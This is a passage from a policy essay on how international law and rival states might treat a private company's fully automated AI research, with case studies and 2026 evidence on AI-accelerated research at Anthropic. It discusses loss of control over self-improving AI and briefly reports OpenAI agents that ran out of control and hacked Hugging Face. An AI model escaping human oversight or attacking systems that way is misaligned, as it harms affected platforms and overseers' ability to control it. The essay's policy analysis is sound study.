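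The ICJ applied similar reasoning to climate change in an advisory opinion of July 2025. It concluded that a state may breach its obligations by failing to regulate private actors adequately, according to Clifford Chance's *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025). Slaughter and May's *ICJ advisory opinion on states' climate-related obligations* explains that the wrongful act can be the state's own failure to regulate emissions with due diligence. A complaining country therefore doesn't have to show that the emissions were acts of the state. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* notes that states also owe the duty to the international community as a whole, so a country can complain even if others have suffered more.

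If the same principle covered AI, America's allies as well as China could complain about a recursion. But the opinion is not binding, and the judges were able to draw on climate treaties and decades of research showing that emissions do harm. Experts, by contrast, still disagree about whether a recursion would be dangerous.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that this disagreement does not excuse inaction. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that states should not delay preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty when the harm could be serious and irreversible. They conclude that the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI, because human extinction would be the greatest possible harm and the risk is not zero.

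Under their argument, a rival would have a claim before anything went wrong, but the argument's foundations are disputed. The United States has long resisted treating precaution as a binding general principle, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content. China has signed but not ratified the main treaty that protects the right to life, so it is badly placed to enforce that treaty. A duty to regulate would also leave open whether a government had to forbid a recursion, license it or merely inspect it.

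### The rule for outer space

States have settled this problem for one industry, space. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a state bears international responsibility for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. It must also authorise and continually supervise what its companies do there. A country with a complaint about a private satellite doesn't need to prove that any government controlled the operator.

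The difference can have odd results for a company like SpaceX, which launches rockets and also trains frontier models through its AI business. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, the United States bears responsibility for SpaceX's activities in orbit, but not for its training runs in Memphis. If SpaceX trained a model in an orbiting data centre, Article VI would presumably apply.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to keep private companies out of space, and the United States, which wanted to let them in. Companies could operate if governments answered for them. A similar agreement on AI would suit triadic coercion, because a rival would know whom to hold responsible and the home government would have a legal reason to supervise its companies.

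No general treaty appears to make states responsible for private AI in this way. Druzin and colleagues describe a 2024 Council of Europe convention as the first binding treaty on the risks of AI. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not specifically address extinction. It also largely exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, an exemption that would cover most of a recursion.

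States show little sign of having gone further since. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (October 2026) proposes a way to assign responsibility for cyber operations that AI systems initiate. It works from the general 2001 Articles and describes a legal gap between states. Because it deals only with cyber operations, it is weak evidence about treaties on AI as a whole.

### A company with government contracts begins a recursion

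Suppose an American company sells models to the Pentagon and voluntarily lets officials test new ones before release. On 1 March it begins a recursion in a rented data centre, and Chinese intelligence finds out. Whether the recursion counts as an act of the United States depends on what else the government has done:

| The government's role | An act of the United States? |
|---|---|
| Buys the company's models and tests them before release | No |
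| Provides much of the company's income, but does not choose its projects | No |
| Owns shares in the company | No, unless it uses them to direct the recursion |
| Instructs the company to carry out the recursion | Yes, under Article 8 |
| Praises the recursion after it begins | Probably not |
| Takes over the recursion and orders it to continue | Yes, under Article 11 |

If the US government's only ties to an AI company are contracts and voluntary testing, the company's conduct cannot be attributed to the United States. But the testing could weaken the government's defence against a claim that it failed to exercise due diligence. Officials who had seen that the company's models could do research unaided would find it harder to claim that they could not have foreseen a recursion. This gives governments a perverse reason not to look too closely, though deliberate ignorance is a risky defence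 when the duty is to be reasonably vigilant.

China could strengthen its case by sending its evidence to the US government, say on 5 March. The US would then be in the same position as Britain after the American warnings about the *Alabama*. But China might have to reveal how it had spied on the company, which could then shut the spies out.

China's greatest difficulty is that no harm has occurred yet. Under Article 14 of the 2001 Articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event happens. If the United States has a duty to prevent a runaway AI from harming China, it has not breached that duty while the AI remains under control. Once the AI has escaped, China may have a strong claim, but too late for it to be useful.

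But a state can breach some duties, such as a duty to assess a risk, before any harm occurs. The International Law Commission says that whether a breach requires damage depends on the obligation. In 2015 the ICJ held that Costa Rica should have assessed the environmental impact of a road it built along its border with Nicaragua, although Nicaragua had not proved significant harm.

China's best early claim is therefore that the United States must investigate the recursion, assess the danger to other countries and consult them. If the United States refused to investigate, China could plausibly say that the United States was in breach, though nobody has tested such a claim for AI. China would find it much harder to argue that the United States had to stop the recursion. It would have to press its case through diplomacy, because neither country accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction over disputes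 between states.

### Whether sabotage could be lawful

Some sabotage may need no legal excuse. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen considered whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to develop AI. They found no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, and thought most such operations would fall short of a use of force, although many lawyers think the Stuxnet attack on Iran was one.

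An operation that is not a use of force can still be an unlawful intervention if it coerces another state over matters that state is entitled to decide for itself. This creates a problem for sabotage deterrence that Corn and Jensen do not discuss. A state that spoils a company's data may only be trying to slow the company down, but if it also demands that Washington change its policy, it is openly trying to coerce Washington. Publishing an escalation ladder, as *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends for MAIM, would supply evidence of coercion.

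Governments disagree about whether a damaging intrusion violates sovereignty even without coercion. Britain has said that no separate rule forbids such intrusions, while France disagrees. China has defended a broad idea of sovereignty in cyberspace, which would make its own sabotage harder to justify.

If the sabotage would otherwise be unlawful, China could call it a countermeasure, which is a normally illegal act meant to make another state stop a breach or repair the harm. A countermeasure requires an earlier breach by the other state, so China would have to rely on its weak claim that Washington had failed to investigate. If that claim were wrong, China would have broken the law.

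A countermeasure must also be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and it may not involve force. The injured state must first ask the other to comply, give notice of the countermeasure, and offer to negotiate, though the International Law Commission allows it to take urgent measures to protect its rights without the notice and offer. Blocking the company's access to its computers for a few days might meet these conditions. Destroying months of research in response to a refusal to hold talks would be disproportionate.

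The Corfu Channel case shows that a state wronged by another can itself break international law by acting alone in response. After the explosions, Britain swept the mines from Albanian waters without permission, saying that it needed them as evidence. The ICJ held Albania responsible for the explosions, but it also held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty.

Self-defence could justify force, including a missile strike, but the UN Charter allows it only in response to an armed attack. Many governments accept that a state may also defend itself against an imminent attack. A famous test of imminence comes from the dispute over the *Caroline*, a privately owned American ship that British forces destroyed in 1837 while it was supplying rebels in Canada. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving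 no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

Hendrycks and Khoja write that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". They consider the threat of sabotage proportionate, given what the winner could do to its rivals. The strategic argument is serious, but the UN Charter refers to armed attacks, not acts of war, and gaining the means to attack is not an attack. In 1981, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor, saying it did so to stop Iraq from building a bomb, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter.

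A company's project is even further from an armed attack than a reactor that belongs to a hostile government. Corn and Jensen think even China's national AI development would be extremely unlikely to qualify as an imminent attack on the United States. Norms may change, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, and states sometimes rewrite the law to deal with new weapons. Until that happens, a government that bombed a data centre and claimed self-defence would probably be breaking international law. Its claim would be weaker still if it feared only that the company would lose control of its AI, because it could not name an attacker.

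Necessity fits the fear of losing control of AI better, because it doesn't require the other state to have done anything wrong. A state may plead necessity if breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and doesn't seriously impair an essential interest of the other state. The nearest precedent is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil after other methods had failed, and no country protested. But the oil was already spilling, and the wreck lay outside any other country's territory.

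The ICJ accepted the plea of necessity in principle in 1997, when Hungary used it to justify abandoning a Danube dam project it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia. The judges said a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. Hungary still lost, because it had other ways to deal with the danger and had helped create the situation.

China would face both objections if it pleaded necessity. Unless there was clearly no time, it would have to ask Washington to act before it could claim that sabotage was the only way to stop a recursion. If Chinese companies were racing towards a recursion too, the United States could argue that China had contributed to the danger. Necessity cannot excuse aggression, so it would not be a defence for a missile strike. Even if the plea succeeded for a cyberattack, China might still have to pay for the damage.

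## How states treat foreign private projects they fear

International law gives a rival state weak grounds for holding the US government responsible for a training run at OpenAI, but governments often blame one another without first making a legal argument. Some governments worried by private actors abroad have pressured the actors' home states, others have attacked the actors directly, and several have done both at once.

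### Pressure on the state that hosts the threat

In *Triadic Coercion* (2018), the political scientists Wendy Pearlman and Boaz Atzili studied about seventy years of Israeli attempts to make neighbouring governments stop militants from attacking Israel, along with evidence from Turkey and India. They found that threats were more likely to work against a strong neighbour than a weak one, even though a weak one is less able to withstand a fight. A government can't take on an armed group unless it is fairly united and has police and intelligence services that obey it.

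Syria's history illustrates the difference. In the 1960s, when coups were frequent, Syrian governments backed Palestinian raids on Israel despite Israeli reprisals. Hafez al-Assad, who took power in 1970, built a much firmer regime, and after a 1974 agreement he kept the Golan Heights frontier quiet for the rest of his life. But he went on supporting groups that attacked Israel from Lebanon, so some of the violence moved there.

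Lebanon was too weak to stop Palestinian attacks on Israel, as Israel wanted. In December 1968, after Palestinian gunmen who had travelled from Beirut attacked an Israeli airliner in Athens, Israeli commandos blew up more than a dozen Lebanese airliners at Beirut airport. Less than a year later, Lebanon signed an agreement that let Palestinian fighters operate from its territory. Punishing a government can also destroy its ability to comply. During the uprising that began in 2000, Israel bombed Palestinian police buildings while demanding that the police arrest militants.

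Pearlman and Atzili also ask why Israel kept threatening governments that couldn't comply. They point to its strategic culture, meaning beliefs and habits in its institutions that made a forceful response seem necessary even when it was likely to backfire. If other states behave the same way, China might threaten Washington over a company's project without good reason to think Washington could stop it.

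The strength that matters here is a state's ability to restrain a particular actor. China has more of it than the United States, though both are strong states by almost any measure, so the finding implies that threats of this kind would work better against China. The finding probably exaggerates how well they would work against either country. Israel usually had a stronger army than the states it threatened, whereas a state that threatened China or the United States would be threatening a nuclear power. The militants had also already killed people, and their hosts gave up little revenue by restraining them. A government that halted its leading AI company would give up a great deal over a harm that hasn't happened.

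Rich states may also punish other countries for acting against their companies. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, because the United States wanted to try her for fraud. Nine days later China detained two Canadians. It denied that it was retaliating, but it freed them in September 2021 on the day Meng left Canada. The case shows that a government with every means of controlling a company may prefer to protect it, although this was not triadic coercion, because Washington wasn't asking Beijing to restrain Huawei.

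### A private rocket company in Zaire

The West German rocket company OTRAG is probably the closest historical parallel to a frontier AI company, because it was a commercial business whose technology had obvious military uses, and neither its home country nor its host country was at war with the states that feared it. The engineer Lutz Kayser founded OTRAG in the mid-1970s to launch satellites cheaply using bundles of many small, identical rockets. In 1976 the company leased about 100,000 square kilometres of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and it flew its first test rocket there the following year.

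The Soviet Union accused West Germany of using OTRAG as cover for a missile programme. West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to build long-range missiles. OTRAG's chairman, Kurt Debus, had worked on the V-2 rocket during the Second World War before running NASA's Kennedy Space Center. The West German government replied that OTRAG was a private company. The accusation was probably false, but the government had no easy way to disprove it, since a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead.

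Zaire came under pressure too. Its neighbours objected to the test range, and Kayser later blamed the Soviet Union and France, which was developing its own Ariane launcher. Zaire cancelled the lease in April 1979, three years after signing it. OTRAG then moved to Libya, where its work also alarmed Western governments. It gave up the Libyan site after about two years, under pressure from West Germany and others, but Libya kept some of the company's equipment and reportedly used it in its own missile programme.

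Pressure on governments therefore forced OTRAG off its first site, but it also pushed the company towards a host that cared much less about foreign opinion. An AI company could try to rent computers abroad, though it would have fewer places to go, because a large training run needs an enormous data centre and chips that the United States can refuse to export. OTRAG was also easier to sacrifice than OpenAI or Anthropic would be, because it never launched a satellite and few West German voters or investors would have missed it.

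### Commercial satellites over Ukraine

Russia attacked a commercial satellite network before it publicly threatened any. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before its troops invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled tens of thousands of modems that used a satellite owned by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's army was a customer. The attack also cut off remote access to about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia in May, but none used force in response.

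Russia made its public threat in October, when the diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov told a United Nations committee that "quasi-civilian" satellites could be legitimate targets for retaliation. He complained that the United States and its allies were using commercial systems in the war, blaming governments for what companies provided. The White House said the next day that it would respond to any attack on American infrastructure. Russian forces jammed signals from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, but carried out no publicly known strike on a commercial satellite.

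Another Russian warning may have reached a company without passing through Washington. In September 2022 Ukraine asked Musk to switch on Starlink near Crimea for a drone attack on Russia's fleet, and he refused. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography, a Russian ambassador had told Musk that an attack on Crimea would lead to a nuclear response. Musk said he didn't want SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation, but he also said American sanctions barred him from providing the service there without government approval.

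If Isaacson's account is right, Musk gave up one use of his company's product partly because a foreign state had frightened him, without any order from his home government. A threat of sabotage might work in the same voluntary way. But Musk gave up very little, because SpaceX's business didn't depend on serving one drone attack and no competitor was waiting to provide the service instead.

### *The Interview* and the attack on Sony Pictures

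North Korea tried triadic coercion to stop a Hollywood film. In June 2014, it learned that Sony Pictures was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill Kim Jong Un. North Korea's ambassador to the United Nations wrote that the film amounted to an act of war and demanded that the American authorities ban it, saying they would otherwise be responsible for encouraging terrorism. The US government had no power to ban the film and did not try.

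Sony was more concerned, and its chief executive in Tokyo had the studio tone down the scene of Kim's death. On 24 November hackers wiped many of the studio's computers, and over the following weeks they published unreleased films, private emails and employees' personal details. On 16 December they threatened violence against cinemas. The largest American chains refused to show the film, and Sony cancelled its release on 17 December.

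On 19 December the FBI blamed North Korea, which denied involvement. The same day, President Obama said Sony had made a mistake by giving in. He later called the attack "cybervandalism" rather than an act of war. Sony released the film online and in more than 300 independent cinemas at Christmas. In January the United States sanctioned ten North Korean individuals and three organisations, a mild penalty for a country already under heavy sanctions.

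North Korea's attack on Sony is good evidence that a home government will tolerate more when the victim is a company. It also shows how a threat can spread through a company's business partners. The cinemas had no stake in the film's politics and dropped it quickly, much as a cloud company might drop a customer that attracted saboteurs. But the government's support then made Sony more determined to release the film. The attack did not delay the release, and it gave the film far more publicity than a comedy normally gets.

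### Iran as victim and attacker

Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts believe the United States and Israel built, damaged Iranian centrifuges. The two countries wanted Iran's government to stop enriching uranium. Because that government owned the centrifuges, nobody had to work out whether the operator was acting for the state, and the people who suffered the damage could also change the policy. Iran replaced the broken machines and kept enriching, and it accepted limits only years later, after heavy sanctions and long negotiations.

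Private companies were involved even here. The worm first infected several Iranian engineering firms, at least some of which worked for the nuclear programme, and probably reached the underground plant at Natanz through them. Between 2011 and 2013, hackers working for Iran flooded the websites of American banks with traffic. American prosecutors later counted 46 corporate victims, most of them financial companies. Some American officials saw the campaign as revenge for Stuxnet and sanctions. A state that can't easily retaliate against the government that attacked it may attack that country's companies instead.

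Iran did so with much more force in 2026, when it struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf and then threatened OpenAI's planned campus in Abu Dhabi. That threat depended on what the United States bombed in Iran, so OpenAI could do nothing to meet its terms.

The strikes were wartime retaliation, so they are poor evidence about preventive sabotage in peacetime. But that distinction may not reassure a company choosing where to build its next data centre.

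### The quarrel over copied models

The US and Chinese governments have already traded accusations over how private AI companies behave. The dispute is over distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, which can give a developer some of a stronger model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. In July 2026, after reports that American officials were considering sanctions on Chinese AI companies over distillation, China's Commerce Ministry accused the US government of "AI hegemony". It said China would take all necessary measures against any action that substantially undermined its interests, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).

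On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency said in a joint advisory that Chinese developers had been copying capabilities from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI since at least late 2024 (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among others, and described developers who bought premium subscriptions in bulk and sent requests by several routes to get round the American companies' rules.

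The agencies added that the companies did this "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness is a much weaker charge than direction, and it wouldn't legally make the copying an act of China. It may still be enough to hold China responsible politically, since a government that knows what its companies are doing can be asked why it lets them continue. Beijing would find this question especially hard to answer because outsiders believe it could stop the copying.

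China's Foreign Ministry told the United States to stop making unfounded accusations. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese AI companies. Chen and Li also quote Liu Wei, a Chinese academic, who accused Washington of forcibly linking the companies' technical work to the Chinese government and military.

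The ministry's threat was meant to deter another state, on behalf of private firms. Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar accusations themselves, yet the ministry's warning was about what the US government might do. This is some evidence that Beijing prefers to deal with Washington when American and Chinese companies are in dispute. It is weaker evidence that Beijing would blame Washington for American research, because the ministry was objecting to the US government's own advisory and possible sanctions.

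The United States has continued to restrict Chinese companies and their suppliers. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). About a week later Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and other Southeast Asian companies, one of them linked to Alibaba. Distillation was at most one of several reasons for these steps. They work without Beijing's cooperation, and they restrict companies that never copied anything as well as those that did.

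### A hotline for AI incidents

The US and China began talking about AI risk in the same month as the advisory. They held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in New York, as China's Commerce Ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US treasury secretary Scott Bessent had met China's vice-premier He Lifeng there on 20 September. Bessent wanted an emergency line for dangers such as escaped AI agents and attacks by non-state groups.

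Bessent was also unusually direct about who is responsible for a private company's AI. Agents from OpenAI had recently run out of control and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI tools. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報 reported in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* that Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible for the attack and said AI laboratories could slow their research at any time. If Washington holds to this view, then when a rival complains about an American company, Washington will tell it to blame the company.

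American officials treat an American company's accident as the fault of its managers, but link copying by Chinese companies to the Chinese government. China likewise describes its companies' copying as ordinary business and the American response as a national campaign. Each government has an interest in calling its own companies private and the other side's companies part of a national effort. A rival's decision about whom to blame may depend more on this habit than on the company's actual independence.

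At their Washington summit later that month, President Trump and President Xi Jinping approved the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, while China said it would take place in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Neither side explained which incidents would justify using the channel, as Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). By mid-November, they still hadn't said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

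Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, proposed more demanding terms. Its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* wanted the November talks to define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control. It also called for rules on which incidents each country must report, how quickly, and what should follow if a country fails to report one. Under such rules, a government would be responsible for at least disclosing its companies' accidents, so Washington would have to make sure that OpenAI and Anthropic reported theirs to it promptly.

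It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue, and that the two sides would compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that China's account of their meeting described no specific safety mechanism. Afterwards, Bessent singled out an agreement that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. On 24 November an opinion article, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next session as scheduled for that month.

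In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri points out that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. He suggests that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Such requirements would still not cover most of an intelligence recursion, but China could use the channel to warn Washington about such a project. Washington could act on a private warning more easily than on a public threat, because officials could halt the work without appearing to give in.

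### Whom a rival would blame, and whom it would hurt

In each of these disputes over private projects, the state that objected blamed a government, but companies and their customers bore much of the cost:

| Private project | Governments blamed | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|
| OTRAG's rockets | West Germany and Zaire | OTRAG, which lost its launch site |
| Satellite services for Ukraine | The United States and its allies | Viasat and its customers |
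| *The Interview* | The United States | Sony Pictures and its employees |
| American data centres in the Gulf | The United States | Amazon and its customers |
| Distillation of American models | China, for knowing about it | Chinese AI companies, if Washington imposes sanctions |

A rival that feared an American company's recursion would therefore probably blame Washington, especially if it had already warned Washington or if the company sold to the Pentagon. But attacking a government is much riskier than blaming it, while the attacks on Viasat and Sony suggest that a state can seriously damage an American company and face only accusations or sanctions. The rival would most likely complain to the government and quietly sabotage the company.

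These cases are more encouraging for direct sabotage than for triadic coercion. Only OTRAG's opponents clearly got a government to act against a private project, and they did it mainly through Zaire, which was poor and had no stake in the company beyond the rent. North Korea failed to get the United States, a far more powerful state, to restrain a film studio. But the film was protected speech and threatened no one's survival. Washington might listen more carefully to a nuclear power that had evidence of a dangerous training run.

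Famous disputes are also a biased sample. If one government quietly asks another to restrain a company and the other agrees, there may be no public record, so triadic coercion could work more often than it did in these cases. The stakes would also be higher with superintelligence, and a state that feared for its existence might take risks that Russia did not take over Starlink.

These states objected to rockets in flight, satellites in use, a film with a public trailer and a release date, and AI models already on sale, all of which they could observe from outside. None of them attacked a private laboratory to stop it from discovering something. To accuse Washington of tolerating a recursion, a state would first have to detect one inside a company that was also training and selling ordinary products.

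## Whether a rival could tell a dangerous company project from ordinary business

When a rival state threatens to sabotage any company that starts an intelligence recursion (fully autonomous AI research), it also promises to leave a company alone if it doesn't start one. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point about threats in general in the 1960s. Threatening to shoot a man if he takes another step works only if he believes that stopping will save him. A company that expects to lose its data centres whatever it does might as well start a recursion and hope to finish before the rival acts.

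A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose a recursion would earn a company $120 billion if nobody attacked, and nothing if somebody did. An attack would also do $100 billion of damage to the rest of its business. A cautious rival attacks only on strong evidence, while a fearful one attacks on weak evidence:

| | Cautious rival | Fearful rival |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack if the company starts a recursion | 60% | 70% |
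| Chance of attack if it doesn't | 5% | 50% |
| Expected earnings from the recursion | $48 billion | $36 billion |
| Extra expected damage from starting it | $55 billion | $20 billion |
| What the company does | Holds back | Goes ahead |

The fearful rival stops a larger share of the recursions that companies start, but it fails to deter this company from starting one. This is because it attacks innocent companies so often that the company would gain little by staying innocent.

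Jason Ross Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers gives a reason to expect rivals to be fearful, which is that a state can misjudge another's AI work in two ways. In a false alarm, the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that China was racing ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. In a missed threat, American spies might overlook a powerful new model design, and China would reach superintelligence first. Because missing a real threat could be fatal, an unsure state may decide to attack. Each side also knows that the other is reasoning this way, which gives both a reason to strike first.

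### What a foreign intelligence service can see

Arnold identifies four obstacles to observing a rival's progress. Easily counted inputs such as chips and data centres don't reliably show how close a project is to superintelligence, because better algorithms or more efficient use of data can matter just as much. Progress may come in bursts too quick for spies to report and officials to act on. The work is spread across many laboratories and sites. Finally, spying is provocative, partly because the information that reveals a rival's progress can also help the spy's country catch up.

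DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 illustrated the weakness of counting chips. The company had needed far less hardware than American developers used for comparable models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

Private development makes a dangerous project harder to identify because a rival has more laboratories to assess. Arnold counted at least a dozen developers of frontier models in the United States alone. Suppose one of twelve has started a recursion, and a rival's analysts correctly flag a recursion 90% of the time but also flag 10% of ordinary projects. On average, even analysts this accurate would flag 0.9 companies that had started a recursion and 1.1 that had not, so more than half of their flags would be false alarms.

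The visible signs are harder to interpret when a data centre serves both customers and the developer's own research. During a recursion, thousands of copies of a model would write code, run experiments and study the results. Customers already pay for AI agents that write code and analyse data, often in the same buildings. A satellite can show how large a data centre is and roughly how much power it uses, but not whether the agents inside are working for a bank or for the developer's research team. OpenAI used about half of its computing for research and training in 2025, and could raise that share to three quarters without constructing any new buildings.

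In other ways companies are easier to watch than a secret government laboratory would be. They sell their models, so a foreign government can buy a subscription and test them. They publish research to attract staff and customers. Companies that sell shares must also warn investors about risks, and foreigners can read the warnings. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet its own threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. The next day the Chinese technology site IT之家 described the warning in detail in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026).

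Employees also carry information out of companies. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and researchers still move between competitors. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI hardware and software while he had secret ties to Chinese companies.

All this helps China more than the United States. Arnold thinks Western laboratories have shockingly lax security, while Chinese ones are harder to infiltrate because they have close ties to a government with few limits on domestic surveillance. American analysts can examine the models that Chinese companies release openly, but these reveal little about what the companies are doing now. China could therefore probably make more selective threats than the United States.

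Even in America, products give a delayed picture of a company's progress. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably conclude that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only after adding the models that Anthropic uses internally.

A company can also hold a model back. UK Parliament's *USA* (2026) records that on 30 November a British MP asked the Foreign Office about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. Such a pause may be a sensible precaution, but Beijing could equally take it to mean that the company wants to keep the model for its own research.

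### A red line through the middle of normal work

The best public evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with research probably explained most of this speedup.

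*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied staffing, computing and the performance of unreleased models. The team was confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. But the estimate that the pace had doubled is rough. Different analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Most of the tasks also had clear answers, and messier work may not be speeding up as much.

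Anthropic is not running an intelligence recursion, because people still direct the research. But a company could reach one by small steps, each of which would look like a sensible way to save researchers' time. People might first stop checking routine code, then stop choosing the experiments, and eventually just read a weekly summary. It is unclear which of these steps would justify sabotage.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two thresholds for automated research in Anthropic's safety policy. A model meets the first if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic says its Mythos 5.2 model does not seem close to doing. The company meets the second if it observes or expects the pace of progress to double, and automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling. Meeting either threshold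 calls for stronger safeguards, but not an automatic halt.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It said it based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Expectations are a sensible basis for a safety policy, because by the time a benchmark reveals faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. They are a much worse basis for a rival state's threat of sabotage, because the rival can test a model that exists but would have to take a forecast on trust or steal it.

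Anthropic also had great trouble working out when it had crossed the line:

- In August it said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. The private version of the same report was less sure, and called it plausible that the factor exceeded two overall, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.
- METR calculated from one set of figures in the private report that the factor was 1.97. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they hadn't.
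- On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened.
- Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the published evidence that the company had already crossed the line. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

If Anthropic's own staff and a team of visiting experts could not agree on whether the company had crossed a limit it had written itself, a foreign intelligence service working from stolen fragments of information is unlikely to do better.

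A vague threat protects the American power grid because a foreign government that is unsure what would bring a response can leave power stations alone. Proponents of MAIM can argue that the red line for AI doesn't need to be exact either, but an AI company can't stay well clear of a recursion without giving up the AI tools its researchers use every day, and its competitors would keep theirs. A vague red line would therefore threaten every leading developer rather than only those with dangerous projects.

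A line based on human control might work better than one based on speed. IT之家 reported that Anthropic told investors it did not intend to let its Claude models design frontier models entirely on their own without effective human oversight, and was considering writing this into its policy. That is close to promising not to start a recursion. But to check this, a rival would need to know who approves each experiment and whether that person understands what they are approving.

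Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, according to *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter from the company to a British parliamentary committee. Such a limit would be hard to enforce with present methods. If it were set at twice the old pace, regulators could not tell whether Anthropic was breaking it, because METR's range runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times that pace.

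### Why the best evidence stays secret

Anthropic gave METR what METR called unprecedented access, on condition that Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published assessment. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

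Zinner notes that the redactions covered forecasts for future models, and Mowshowitz adds that they also covered the analysis of what might slow further acceleration. A rival would want this information to judge how close Anthropic was to a recursion.

This conflict is hard to avoid because the most convincing proof that a company has automated its research would be a description of how it did so, which a competitor could use to do the same. Arnold's worry about espionage is therefore especially serious for companies. If Chinese spies obtained the redacted pages, American officials could not tell whether the spies wanted to monitor Anthropic or copy it, and they might well want to do both.

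Even a friendly legislature has had trouble getting the evidence. In late November the British committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. Anthropic refused on 4 December, saying that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. It accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and saying that the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

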